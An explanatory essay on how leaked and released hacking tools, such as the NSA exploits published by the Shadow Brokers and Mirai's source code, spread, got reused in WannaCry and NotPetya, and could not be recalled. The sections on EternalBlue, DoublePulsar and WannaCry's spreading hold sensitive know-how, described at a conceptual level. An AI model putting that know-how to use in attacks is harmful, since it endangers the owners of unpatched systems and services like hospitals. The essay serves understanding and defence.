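# Leaked state hacking tools and released malware source code: why they could not be recalled

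## Exploits, malware and what it would mean to recall them

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic intelligence service. Nobody has shown publicly who the members are or how they got the tools. The group released further batches until the spring of 2017, and by the end of that June other attackers had built one of the tools into WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of malware (software written to hijack or damage computers) that spread around the world.

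On 30 September 2016, seven weeks after the Shadow Brokers' first post, a hacking forum user called Anna-senpai posted the source code of Mirai, malware that had taken over hundreds of thousands of cheap internet-connected devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers. Its operators had just used these devices to swamp KrebsOnSecurity, the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) reported the posting the next day and correctly predicted that many new networks of hijacked devices would follow. In December 2017, when the Justice Department announced the guilty plea of Paras Jha, the man behind the pseudonym, it noted that other criminals had used versions of Mirai in a variety of attacks since he posted the code.

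### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a device that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. It may be a subtle mistake deep inside an operating system, or something as crude as one factory password shared by every camera of a model, the kind of flaw the original Mirai relied on. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. News reports often blur the two terms, but the difference matters for recall because defenders can remove a vulnerability from their own machines even when they cannot reach the attacker's copy of the exploit.

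The usual way to remove a vulnerability is a patch, an update that fixes it on each machine where somebody installs the update. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, though published definitions differ slightly. The *zero day attack* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, requires that the vulnerability was previously unknown. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) instead counts vulnerabilities that attackers used before a patch was publicly available, and found 90 in 2025. A vulnerability that the maker knows about but has not fixed can meet the second definition but not the first. Under either definition, a vulnerability is no longer a zero-day once it is patched, but the exploit still works against every machine whose owner has not installed the update.

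Some malware needs a person to place it on each machine, but a worm spreads from machine to machine without a person's help. The glossary of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA's *Explore Terms*, adds that a worm is "self-contained". Mirai only comes close to that standard, because infected devices searched for the next victims but a separate program run by the attacker did the infecting. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017), a seven-month study of the malware, calls it "worm-like".

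Devices infected in this way form a botnet, a group that one operator controls from a computer called the command server. Mirai's operators mostly ordered distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices flood a target with traffic until it stops working. A botnet depends on its command server, so seizing the server leaves the infected devices without orders, whereas a worm can operate without a command server.

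The last distinction is between source code and the compiled program. Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit, and other software translates it into the compiled program, a set of instructions for a particular type of processor. Only the compiled program reaches a victim's device, but experts can learn a good deal from it. Before Mirai's source code was public, engineers at the internet company Akamai had worked out from captured samples how infected devices communicated with their command server, and they used this to pose as an infected device and listen for orders. Altering a compiled program, however, is slow, specialised work. With the source code, someone of modest skill can add a new list of passwords or a new exploit and compile the result into a variant, a program made by changing another program's code. The release also helped defenders, as Antonakakis and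 colleagues relied on the code to design their measurements.

### Leak, release and resale

A hacking tool that only its maker holds can reach other people by three routes. One is a leak, in which the tool is stolen and then published, as happened with the tools the Shadow Brokers released.

Jha released Mirai's source code by choice. In his forum post he presented this as retirement, saying that he had made his money, that the security industry was now watching such devices, and that his botnet was shrinking. He wrote that it had once reached 380,000 devices, but that internet providers had begun cleaning up after the attack on Krebs and he could now gather only about 300,000. These were a criminal's boasts; Antonakakis and colleagues measured between 200,000 and 300,000 that September. Krebs called the motive an open question, but noted that malware authors often publish their code when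 investigators get close, so that they are not the only people who have it when the police arrive with a search warrant. If that was Jha's reason, he was counting on the copies being impossible to recall, since having the code would point to him as its author only while nobody else had it.

Resale is less visible to the public because the code goes to a buyer. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker under written contracts that included further payments for support. His employer had meant the software only for the US government and selected allies. The broker advertises itself as a reseller to various customers, including the Russian government. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor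 Sentenced to 87 Months*. He received up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and, by his own admission, cost his employer $35 million.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in 2025. In February a customer of a surveillance company was using it. By the summer a suspected Russian espionage group had planted it on Ukrainian websites, and at the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google's researchers do not know how the kit passed between them, though they suspect an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. In *Coruna Exploit* (2026), the phone-security company iVerify says it believes that a state, very likely the United States, built the kit, and that someone leaked or stole it and then resold it. This is an assessment, and the chain of custody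 is not documented. If iVerify is right, Coruna began as a state tool that was leaked or stolen, like the Shadow Brokers' tools, and then spread through resale.

Some of this trade is ordinary business for the firms involved. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of 2025's zero-day exploitation to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began tracking it.

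The routes differ in how many people end up with a copy and whether anybody can list them, and both affect recall. After publication, the number of holders is unknown and anyone can add to it. After a sale, there may be only a handful, each with some reason to keep the code scarce, because an exploit that many people use attracts attention and then a patch. The Williams case suggests that recall is difficult even then. Investigators knew the seller, the buyer and the terms, and the US government took action against a Russian cyber-tools broker on the day Williams was sentenced. The court ordered him to give up money, a house and jewellery, but the Justice Department reported no return of the eight components.

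### Four senses of recall

Recalling code, unlike recalling a car or contaminated food, can mean four different things, and most disagreement over whether someone could "take back" a tool comes from confusing them. Three counts help to distinguish them: how many people hold a copy of the code, how many devices it is running on, and how many devices it would work on if someone tried it.

- **Retrieving copies** means bringing the number of unauthorised holders to zero, by getting every copy back or seeing it destroyed.
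- **Stopping distribution** means that the number of holders no longer grows. Those who already have the code keep it.
- **Disabling what is running** means bringing the number of devices on which the code is active to zero. The attacker's own files stay where they are.
- **Making the code useless** means bringing the number of devices on which it would work to zero. Anyone may still own a copy, and it does them no good.

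Each of these can succeed partly, when a count falls without reaching its target. Success with one count also guarantees little about the others, as the Mirai malware showed. Mirai did not survive a restart, so an owner could clear an infected camera by switching it off and on again. But KrebsOnSecurity reported that other infected devices were scanning the internet so constantly that the camera could be reinfected within minutes unless the owner changed its password. An owner had to do both, because a new password made the code useless against that camera but did not remove malware already in its memory. Some devices had passwords fixed by the manufacturer, which their owners could not change.

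European law already makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a recall as any measure aiming at the "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system, which combines retrieving copies with disabling what is running. Measures to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market are called withdrawal, which corresponds to stopping distribution. The 2026 amendments added other definitions to *Article 3* and left the one for recall in place. Neither the recall nor the withdrawal definition covers the remaining sense above, making a system useless by changing the things it acts on. A measure counts as a recall in law if it aims at return or disabling, even if it fails, whereas the question about Mirai and the NSA's tools is whether any such measure worked.

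A manufacturer can recall cars with faulty brakes because it can trace most of the owners, each car is in only one place, and nobody can make another thousand overnight. It can end distribution by stopping sales, retrieve the cars by calling them in, and disable them by keeping them off the road until a garage has replaced the brakes, though this costs money. The counterpart of making the code useless would be closing the roads, which a car recall doesn't require.

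A stolen password, by contrast, can be made useless without being recovered. No one can erase it from a thief's memory or be sure that the thief has not passed it on, but when the account's owner changes it, every copy stops working at once, including those nobody knows about. This works because one person controls the only account that the password opens. Mirai also carried a list of passwords, but they opened hundreds of thousands of devices belonging to different owners in dozens of countries, most of whom did not know that anything was wrong.

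Published source code is hard to recall because readers keep their copies after the publisher withdraws the original. Disabling malware that is already running doesn't stop someone from building it again from the source. People also modify the code and share new versions, so even a perfect search for the original text would miss much of what came from it. The code would become useless only if something every version needs, such as an unpatched vulnerability, disappeared.

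Hacking code, like a recipe, can't be recalled once people have copied it. The problem is worst for source code, because people can use it to make variants. Potential victims can respond much as they would to a leaked password, by securing the systems it gives access to, but those systems have many owners, and each must secure their own.

### The claim under examination

Once hacking code is public, nobody can retrieve the copies or stop their distribution. Defenders can disable what is running and make the code useless, but only in part.

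The claim that copies could not be recalled rests on the fact that downloading a file leaves the original in place and takes almost no effort. SecurityWeek makes the common argument that Jha's guilty plea came too late to stop Mirai, because the code was already public and criminals have built on it ever since. This is good evidence that arresting an author doesn't stop the use of published code, but weaker evidence that copies can't be recalled, since prosecuting an author is different from hunting down copies, and a failure to recall code means little if nobody tried. The claim would be in doubt if a determined effort had removed a published tool from circulation or kept it from people who wanted it.

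Defenders could disable released malware or make it useless only in part, and the early figures for Mirai support this. Infections peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November 2016, after one variant had acquired an exploit for home routers, and had fallen to roughly 100,000 by late February 2017, five months after the release. That was still enough infected devices for a botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues think the best explanation for the drop is that the German operator Deutsche Telekom patched its routers soon after the attack, and they suspect that other network operators also acted. They infer this from the timing and from where the infections disappeared, so it is uncertain how much each measure contributed.

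Patches can block the Coruna kit, but they do not take away what attackers learned from it. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the kit does not work against the latest version of the iPhone's operating system, but it does work against phones still running versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. The same researchers warn that several groups have acquired the kit's techniques and can adapt them to newly found vulnerabilities.

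## Exclusive control and its loss: the Shadow Brokers leak

Exclusive control over a hacking capability means that only its maker has it and can use it. The NSA has a similar concept, NOBUS ("nobody but us"), which it applies to vulnerabilities that it believes only the United States can exploit. If the agency decides that a flaw is NOBUS, it sees no need to have the flaw patched and keeps it for its own operations. This judgment matters because the NSA's targets and American companies run the same software, so a flaw left open in the targets' systems stays open in the companies' systems too.

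Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, explained the reasoning with an example from codebreaking. If exploiting a weakness in an encryption system requires "four acres of Cray computers in the basement" (Cray makes supercomputers), hardly anyone else can do it. In Hayden's view, the NSA therefore has no ethical or legal duty to get the weakness fixed and may use it.

The barrier in that example is physical, since a rival could learn every detail of the weakness and still lack the machines. For most of what the Shadow Brokers published, the barrier was the skill and time needed to find a flaw in Windows and write code that exploits it reliably. The finished code runs on an ordinary laptop. "Nobody but us" could therefore be true of these tools only while no rival found the same flaw, nobody stole the code, and no target captured the code when the NSA used it.

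The agency had reason to doubt even the first condition. According to an internal memo from 2012, other states were improving their skills, and documents leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was buying zero-day exploits from sellers who could sell the same exploit again. The other two conditions concern secrecy. In May 2017, after that secrecy had failed, Hayden said that he could not defend the agency for holding such tools if it could not keep them safe.

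### From auction to publication

In their first post, on 13 August 2016, the Shadow Brokers claimed to have files from the Equation Group, security companies' name for a hacking group that most researchers believe is part of the NSA. They published a sample and an encrypted archive, and invited bids for the rest. The sample contained tools for exploiting flaws in products from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet (Fortune, 2016), mainly firewalls, which filter traffic at the edge of a network. The auction found no buyer, even though the Intercept reported within a week that documents from Edward Snowden, the contractor who had leaked NSA files in 2013, confirmed that the tools were genuine.

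At the end of October the Shadow Brokers published a list of servers that the Equation Group had supposedly broken into. Their post of 8 January 2017 was more informative because it listed the names of files and folders. According to *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security company Check Point, this list clearly indicated that they held the NSA's Windows exploits. Anyone at the agency who read it could therefore see what the Shadow Brokers had, three months before they published the exploits.

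On 8 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published the password to encrypted files they had posted in 2016. They wrote that they did so partly in response to President Trump's missile strike on a Syrian airfield. People who had already downloaded the files could now open their copies, so much of the distribution had happened before the contents were readable.

The Windows tools followed on 14 April 2017 in a batch titled "Lost in Translation". This batch mattered most because it included the exploit used in WannaCry and NotPetya.

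### A ready-made set

That exploit, EternalBlue, attacked the Windows service that shares files and printers between computers, known as SMB after its protocol, Server Message Block. Windows often had the service switched on by default, listening for requests from other computers, and the vulnerable versions would process certain requests from a sender who had not logged in. EternalBlue sent requests whose stated sizes did not match their contents. According to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017), an arithmetic error then made the service copy more data into memory than it had set aside room for. The overflow let the attacker place instructions where the computer would run them.

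EternalBlue needed no action by the victim because it attacked a service that was already listening for network connections. Most malware of the time relied on somebody opening an attachment or following a link. The Register's *Script kiddies pwn 1000s of Windows boxes using leaked NSA hack tools* (2017) lists two requirements: the machine ran a vulnerable version of Windows, and the attacker could reach its SMB service over a network. The attacker's code also ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gave it control of the whole machine rather than of one user's account.

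EternalRomance attacked the same service through another flaw, which made Windows mistake one type of message for another. According to Symantec's *Buckeye*, a 2019 study of a spying group that exploited the same flaw, such a tool must also learn the layout of the target's memory before it can take control, and EternalRomance had its own way of doing so. The batch contained two more SMB exploits, EternalSynergy and EternalChampion, so an attacker had others to try if one did not suit a particular machine.

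The NSA had a small backdoor, DoublePulsar, that let an attacker send further commands to a machine after breaking in. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, said in Threatpost's *NSA’s DoublePulsar Kernel Exploit In Use Internet-Wide* that it could confirm its presence when signalled, remove itself, or load and run any program the attacker sent. It was hard to notice because it used the existing file-sharing connection and wrote nothing to disk. Like Mirai, it disappeared when the machine restarted.

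Once DoublePulsar was installed on a machine, anyone could use it to deliver any malware. Tentler called it a "loading dock" in CyberScoop's *That was fast*, and said that a sensible attacker would load their own malware and then remove the backdoor so that nobody else could use it.

Operators used these pieces through FuzzBunch, a framework in which they chose a target, picked an exploit and launched it, much as in Metasploit, a toolkit that professional security testers use. The set also included programs that checked which exploits would work on a machine before an attack. All four SMB exploits installed the same backdoor, so the operator could continue in the same way whichever one had succeeded.

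Published exploits often need considerable work to become reliable, but the NSA had already done that work. Jake Williams, who runs the security company Rendition InfoSec, told Threatpost that with some of the exploits a user only had to enter a value such as the target's internet address and start the program. Within days, other people had posted manuals and video tutorials. People with little skill could therefore use the tools without having the source code or understanding the flaws, whereas much of the reuse of Mirai involved editing its source code. The NSA had benefited from the same qualities because its own operators needed reliable tools, but nothing in the tools limited their use to those operators.

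### The NSA's years of use and the March patch

The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for "more than five years", so the agency must have had it by early 2012. In *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, Bruce Schneier infers that the NSA discovered the flaw after 2010, when the US government set up a process for deciding which vulnerabilities to disclose. But "more than five years" gives only a latest date, so the NSA could have found the flaw before 2010. The agency's critics and defenders still disagree about whether it should have told Microsoft during those years.

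According to the Post, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning that EternalBlue might have been stolen. The public record fits this account. Itkin and Cohen report that the list of files appeared on 8 January, that Microsoft cancelled its regular monthly patches on 14 February, and that it published the February and March fixes together on 14 March. These included bulletin MS17-010, which fixed the SMB flaws that EternalBlue and EternalRomance exploited. This evidence doesn't show when the NSA gave the warning, or whether the January list prompted it rather than the auction five months earlier.

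When the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, Microsoft had been offering the patch for a month, so the flaw was no longer a zero-day under either definition. The NSA had lost exclusive control of the tool, but defenders had a head start, which helped only where they had updated their machines. Microsoft had made no public patch for Windows XP or Windows Server 2003, which it no longer supported but many organisations still ran.

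The March patches did not cover everything in the batch, either. Itkin and Cohen found that Microsoft did not fix the flaw behind a leaked exploit, EpMo, until 9 May, and did not announce the fix. EpMo was therefore a public exploit for an unpatched flaw for more than three weeks. It was less dangerous than EternalBlue because it only gave fuller control to an attacker who was already on the machine.

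### Counting the machines that carried DoublePulsar

Nobody could count the people who had downloaded the tools, but researchers could count some of the machines on which somebody had used them, because DoublePulsar answered a particular signal in a recognisable way. For *DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017), Below0Day scanned the internet for machines with port 445 open, which Windows file sharing uses, and found about 5.5 million. It then ran a script that sent the signal to each address and checked the reply. SC Media's *DoublePulsar malware spreading rapidly in the wild following Shadow Brokers dump* reported several rival counts, which differed widely.

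| Date in 2017 | Who counted | Machines with DoublePulsar | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Below0Day | 30,626 | Below0Day |
| 20 April | Dan Tentler, from a search engine's records | 15,196 | The Register |
| 21 April | Below0Day | 56,586 | Below0Day |
| 21 April | Binary Edge | 106,410 | SC Media |
| 23 April | Dan Tentler, from repeated scans | about 143,000 | SC Media |
| 24 April | Binary Edge | 183,107 | SC Media |
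| before 12 May | Check Point Research | more than 400,000 | Check Point Research |

Part of the difference is real growth, because attackers kept installing the backdoor. When the researcher Kevin Beaumont put a deliberately vulnerable machine online, someone infected it within 15 minutes, according to CyberScoop's *Leaked NSA tools, now infecting over 200,000 machines, will be weaponized*. But growth can't explain why Binary Edge found almost twice as many infected machines as Below0Day on the same day. The detection method can't explain it either, since Silicon UK reports that Binary Edge also looked for open port 445 and used the same detection script. The two companies probably reached different sets of machines. A scan of the whole internet takes many hours (Below0Day's first took more than eleven), some machines do not answer in time, and others restart and lose the backdoor before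 the scanner reaches them.

Binary Edge's daily totals, listed in Computing's *'Beautiful' NSA hacking tool DoublePulsar infects almost 200,000 Windows PCs*, also suggest that scan coverage varied. The totals rose by fewer than 10,000 between Friday and Saturday, and by nearly 49,000 between Saturday and Sunday. Attackers may have infected more machines on Sunday, but a more complete scan would also have raised the total.

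Some figures were projections rather than counts. Tentler's low figure of 20 April came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Shodan had confirmed about 45,000 infections when its chief executive, John Matherly, projected about 100,000. He told CyberScoop that he based the estimate on an infection rate of 0.04 per cent among more than 2 million machines, which would give only about 800. He probably meant 4 per cent, which gives about 80,000, much closer to his projection.

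Percentages caused similar confusion, because some researchers divided by all machines with the port open and others only by those without the patch. Tentler's figure of about 3 per cent on 23 April used the first method, and the 25 per cent that followed used the second. SC Media calls Below0Day's millions of hosts "vulnerable", although an open port does not show whether the owner has installed the patch.

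Microsoft at first told reporters that it doubted the counts, and later said only that customers with up-to-date software were safe. Separate teams found tens of thousands of infected machines within a week, and even the lower counts kept rising, so Microsoft could reasonably doubt the exact totals but hardly the scale. If anything, the scans missed machines, because they could not detect infections behind company firewalls, where one infected computer could reach many others.

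The figure from Check Point Research is the hardest to compare. It covers about 150 countries, but the company does not explain how it calculated the figure, which may include machines infected at different times, whereas a scan counts only those infected at that moment.

The counts do not show how many attackers were involved, and Check Point Research did not know whether the wave came from one or several. Tentler ruled out the NSA because infecting so many machines had become trivial for anyone with the tools.

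### Buckeye and Jian

Before the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools in 2016 and 2017, other groups were already using versions of at least two of its exploits, so the NSA had already lost exclusive control of those.

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group it calls Buckeye had used a variant of DoublePulsar more than four months before the Shadow Brokers' first post. Buckeye, which other researchers link to China, had been spying on organisations since at least 2009. On 31 March 2016 it attacked a target in Hong Kong with a tool that installed the variant, and an hour later it used the tool on an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec found that the tool exploited two Windows flaws, both zero-days at the time. One was the flaw behind EternalRomance, though accounts of the case sometimes say that Buckeye had EternalBlue.

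Buckeye probably did not get its copy from the people who supplied the Shadow Brokers. Its variant of DoublePulsar was newer than the one that later leaked, with support for Windows 8.1 and an extra layer of disguise that the original developers may have added. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, which suggests that it had only a few pieces of the set. Symantec thinks Buckeye most likely recorded the network traffic of an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from what it saw. The company also considers a poorly secured NSA server and a rogue insider as possible sources, but finds less technical evidence for either.

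If Symantec is right, the NSA lost exclusive control of its exploit by using it. A target that records its network traffic has a copy of any exploit sent to it. But Buckeye could not simply replay the recording. It used its own zero-day to read the target's memory, which took skill. This loss was less serious than a leak, because only a capable group could benefit, and such a group has good reason to keep the exploit secret. Symantec identified a handful of victim organisations in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam.

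Even so, somebody went on using Buckeye's exploit tool until at least September 2018, although the group had seemed to vanish in mid-2017. Symantec also found a version compiled in March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft had patched the remaining flaw. Symantec does not know whether Buckeye passed the tool on or kept operating under another identity.

The other case, Jian, required less skill from the copier. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that attackers were already using, and attributed the attacks to a Chinese group known as APT31. The defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin had caught the exploit and reported it, which suggests an American target. The exploit gave attackers administrator rights on a machine they had already entered. Four years later Itkin and Cohen searched for other programs containing the exploit's unusual table of settings, and the matches were NSA files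 from the Shadow Brokers' April batch. One of them, EpMe, exploited the same flaw and dated from 2013 or earlier.

One group had evidently copied the other, and several details suggest that Jian, the Chinese version, was the copy. The two programs shared arbitrary features that did not affect whether the exploit worked, including a meaningless string of two Asian characters used as a printer driver's name. Both named a window "h", as the NSA's exploits had done since 2008. Jian also contained instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. These made sense in the NSA's collection, because EpMe shared a module with EpMo, which did work on Windows 2000, but a developer starting afresh would have had no reason to write them. Jian even contained a note that wrongly described the flaw as an overflow.

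Itkin and Cohen conclude from this that APT31 obtained the actual EpMe files, for both 32-bit and 64-bit Windows, and rebuilt them as Jian in 2014. They cannot completely rule out a common source that both sides copied, but they found no trace of one and think it unlikely. They suggest that APT31 captured the files during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, captured them on a third party's network that both sides had entered, or took them from the NSA's own attack servers.

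Under NOBUS, the NSA judges whether a rival has the resources and skill to exploit a vulnerability. APT31 appears not to have fully understood this one but exploited it for at least two years, because much of the skilled work had already been done in the exploit it copied. So a rival that could not exploit a flaw on its own can gain that ability when the NSA uses the flaw against it.

There is no public evidence that anyone outside the NSA and its partners had EternalBlue before the Shadow Brokers did, but someone could have had it without being detected. Symantec's Eric Chien told CBS News that Buckeye's use of the tools was the first such case the company had seen, and that it had gone unnoticed for two years. Itkin and Cohen could trace Jian to its source only because the NSA's original had by then become public. If a rival has copied a tool that never leaked, outside researchers have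 no original to compare the copy with, and would most likely credit the rival with inventing it, as they did with Jian.

### Who took the files, and how

Theories about the source of the leak, none proven, began with the dates on the files. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, noted that the newest files in the August 2016 sample dated from June 2013, days after the first newspaper reports based on Snowden's documents. Weaver thought that the NSA might then have unknowingly shut out an intruder while checking its systems for the source of the reports. But file dates are easy to change, and a thief could have removed everything newer.

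Bruce Schneier's *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*, which quotes Weaver, concluded that the thief was probably an outsider and probably a government, which had kept the files secret for three years before revealing that it had them. Later evidence fits a theft around 2013, though it does not prove one. The EpMe and EpMo files in the April 2017 batch date from mid-2013. The leaked version of DoublePulsar also lacked the code for Windows 8.1, which came out in October 2013, whereas Buckeye's copy included it.

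Snowden thought Russia was the natural suspect and read the August post as a warning that whoever held the files could prove the United States was behind attacks launched from the server they came from. This was plausible because US officials were then accusing Russia of breaking into the computers of American political parties. But the argument rests on motive, and nobody has published technical evidence for it. A hacked attack server would also explain the leaked tools better than the internal NSA documents in the April batch.

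Others suspected an insider. Fortune reported in September 2016 that officials leading the FBI's investigation had discounted both a leaker like Snowden and a break-in at the NSA's headquarters. An employee or contractor could still have let a copy leave the building, deliberately or not. A month later the Washington Post reported that the lead suspect was Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home an enormous quantity of NSA data. Martin was convicted only of retaining the material. The Shadow Brokers kept posting messages signed with their cryptographic key while he was in custody, so he was not writing the posts, but someone could still have copied the files from his collection.

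David Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, said in 2019 that perhaps only the Russians knew who was behind the leak, and that even their involvement was uncertain. The date of the theft is also uncertain. If it took place in 2013, somebody outside the NSA had its tools for about three years before the Shadow Brokers' first post, and could have used them or passed them on during that time.

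## Reuse: EternalBlue in WannaCry and NotPetya

Within eleven weeks of the April 2017 leak, two worms that used EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya, had disrupted hospitals, ports and factories around the world. The US government attributes WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia.

Attackers can reuse someone else's tool in three ways, which need different amounts of skill. Running the tool as it is takes little more than a copy and a manual. Whoever installed DoublePulsar on tens of thousands of machines that April reused it this way. Embedding a tool, which means building its code into a new program with a different purpose, takes enough programming to make two unrelated pieces of code work together. Porting a tool, which means changing its code so that it works on targets the original could not attack, takes an understanding of the flaw it exploits.

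Porting an exploit can be difficult, but once somebody publishes a ported version, other people can run it without changes. Some people who ported the NSA's tools were trying to help defenders.

### Running the tools as they were

The security company Check Point recorded the first large wave of traffic from the leaked tools on 21 April, a week after the leak and three weeks before WannaCry. The company believes the attackers were most likely installing DoublePulsar.

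EternalRocks, a worm that appeared on 18 May, falls between running the leaked tools and embedding them. Its author packed seven of the tools into one program: two that examined the target, the four SMB exploits and DoublePulsar. *EternalBlue*, a 2018 study by Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues for the security company Quick Heal, counts 12 Windows exploits in the batch, of which EternalRocks used four.

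EternalRocks gave its author control of machines for later attacks, but it carried no ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key). It waited a day before downloading its main components, and its files used WannaCry's name, which could mislead anyone who found them.

### How WannaCry's authors used the leak

WannaCry began to spread on Friday 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded $300 in bitcoin.

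The security company Tripwire, which experimented with the leaked tools, thought an NSA operator would have used DoublePulsar to load a spying program that reported back, and so would have stayed in control of the attack. WannaCry's developers kept the method of breaking in, but they replaced the operator with code that searched for the next victim, and they replaced the spying program with ransomware.

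Microsoft published an analysis of WannaCry's components while the attack was still under way. The exploit came from publicly available code for EternalBlue. The instructions that took control of the computer's kernel seemed to be a copy of DoublePulsar's, which the attackers had adjusted to launch the ransomware on both 32-bit and 64-bit machines. The ransomware itself did not come from the leak, and the attackers had used earlier versions of it without EternalBlue.

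RiskSense, a company that tests its clients' security, worked out how EternalBlue functioned and on 9 May published source code that testers could use to check for unpatched machines. WannaCry appeared three days later. BAE Systems, a defence and security company, compared the two and reported that WannaCry's developers had probably copied at least part of RiskSense's code. An FBI agent cited this finding in a U.S. Department of Justice affidavit, and added that people using a North Korean internet address had been reading about the development of code for the flaw EternalBlue exploits.

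Anyone could already run EternalBlue when RiskSense published its source code, but that code was easier to build into another program than the compiled tool was. The timing suggests that this helped the malware authors, though they might have managed without it.

Once WannaCry had infected a computer, it searched for others by trying every address on the local network, which explains why large organisations suffered so badly. It also tried random addresses on the internet and, when one answered, the addresses next to it. Each newly infected machine did the same, so nobody chose the victims after the first infections.

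How WannaCry infected the first computers is less certain. Microsoft found no direct evidence but considered two explanations likely: emails that tricked people into running the malware, or direct attacks on computers whose file-sharing service was open to the internet. Later evidence from Britain favours direct attacks. The health service's IT body traced the spread there to the internet and the network connecting health service sites, and found no case of it spreading through the service's email system.

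The exploit code in WannaCry worked only against Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and older versions, so it did not spread to computers running Windows 10. The attackers wrote the ransom note in 28 languages, doubled the price after three days and threatened that the files would be lost after seven. Paying rarely helped because, although the malware could decrypt files with the right key, it had no automatic way to match a payment to a victim. The few people who reported getting their files back had first contacted the attackers with proof of payment.

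### Infections and countries

WannaCry would have infected many more computers if a researcher had not activated a kill switch that evening. Even so, published totals range from 200,000 to more than 300,000 infected computers.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, gives the lowest estimate of WannaCry's spread, at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Kulkarni and colleagues give more than 230,000 in over 150 countries. The White House figure, reported in MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017), is more than 300,000 in 150 countries.

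These totals are hard to reconcile because nobody could inspect the machines directly. The FBI, for example, identified victims in California from the internet addresses that had looked up a web domain written into WannaCry's code. Many computers in an office can share one address, so this method can miss infections. It can also overstate the damage, because computers infected after the researcher activated the kill switch also looked up the domain but kept their files. It is safe to say only that WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers.

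### The damage to England's National Health Service

The best-documented damage was in England's National Health Service (NHS), which the attackers had not singled out. According to the National Audit Office, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 and locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infection but lost services because they shut down email and other systems as a precaution or depended on data from an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 family doctors' practices.

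Officials first counted 37 infected trusts and later reclassified three of them as disrupted but not infected. The FBI's affidavit still uses 37.

Staff at some trusts went back to pen and paper. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about one per cent of the total, but trusts disconnected others to protect them. Some hospitals could not send scan results to the doctors who needed them. Five hospitals had to divert ambulances.

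NHS England recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments between 12 and 18 May. That count left out follow-up appointments, so officials estimated a total of about 19,494 from the normal ratio of follow-ups to first appointments. At least 139 patients with a possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. Nobody counted the cancelled appointments at family doctors' practices or the patients ambulances took elsewhere.

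Trusts reported no harm to patients, but the NHS relied on its usual reporting channels and did not follow up the patients affected, so some harm may have gone unrecorded. No NHS organisation paid the ransom. When the National Audit Office reported, the NHS had not calculated the cost of the attack. All the infected organisations were running versions of Windows that lacked the patch or that Microsoft no longer supported.

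### Who was behind WannaCry

In December 2017 Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, wrote that WannaCry had cost billions and that North Korea was "directly responsible", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). Nine months later US prosecutors published charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* accused Park of belonging to a North Korean state hacking team that security companies call the Lazarus Group. It also linked the group to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

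In February 2021 the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment of Park and two other men, alleging that they were members of North Korea's military intelligence agency. No court has tried the case.

Anyone could have copied the leaked code, so it could not help investigators identify who wrote WannaCry. They had to rely on the rest of the malware and on the servers and accounts behind it. The earliest version of WannaCry contained an unusual table of data that the FBI had also found in malware from other Lazarus Group attacks. Somebody using North Korean internet addresses had logged in to a server that later controlled another early version. The FBI found no public copy of the ransomware's source code, so whoever produced the May version had probably written the earlier ones or worked with the people who had.

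Shortly after the attack, Tripwire warned that similarities with North Korean malware could have been planted to mislead investigators. That doubt was reasonable when the similarities were the only evidence, but it became less convincing once the FBI had also connected the servers and email accounts, since a forger would have needed access to them.

### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017. Its creators got in without EternalBlue by breaking into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes, and hiding a backdoor in the program's updates. According to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, most companies operating in Ukraine became infected. These included the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinationals, from which NotPetya spread through the parent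 companies' networks.

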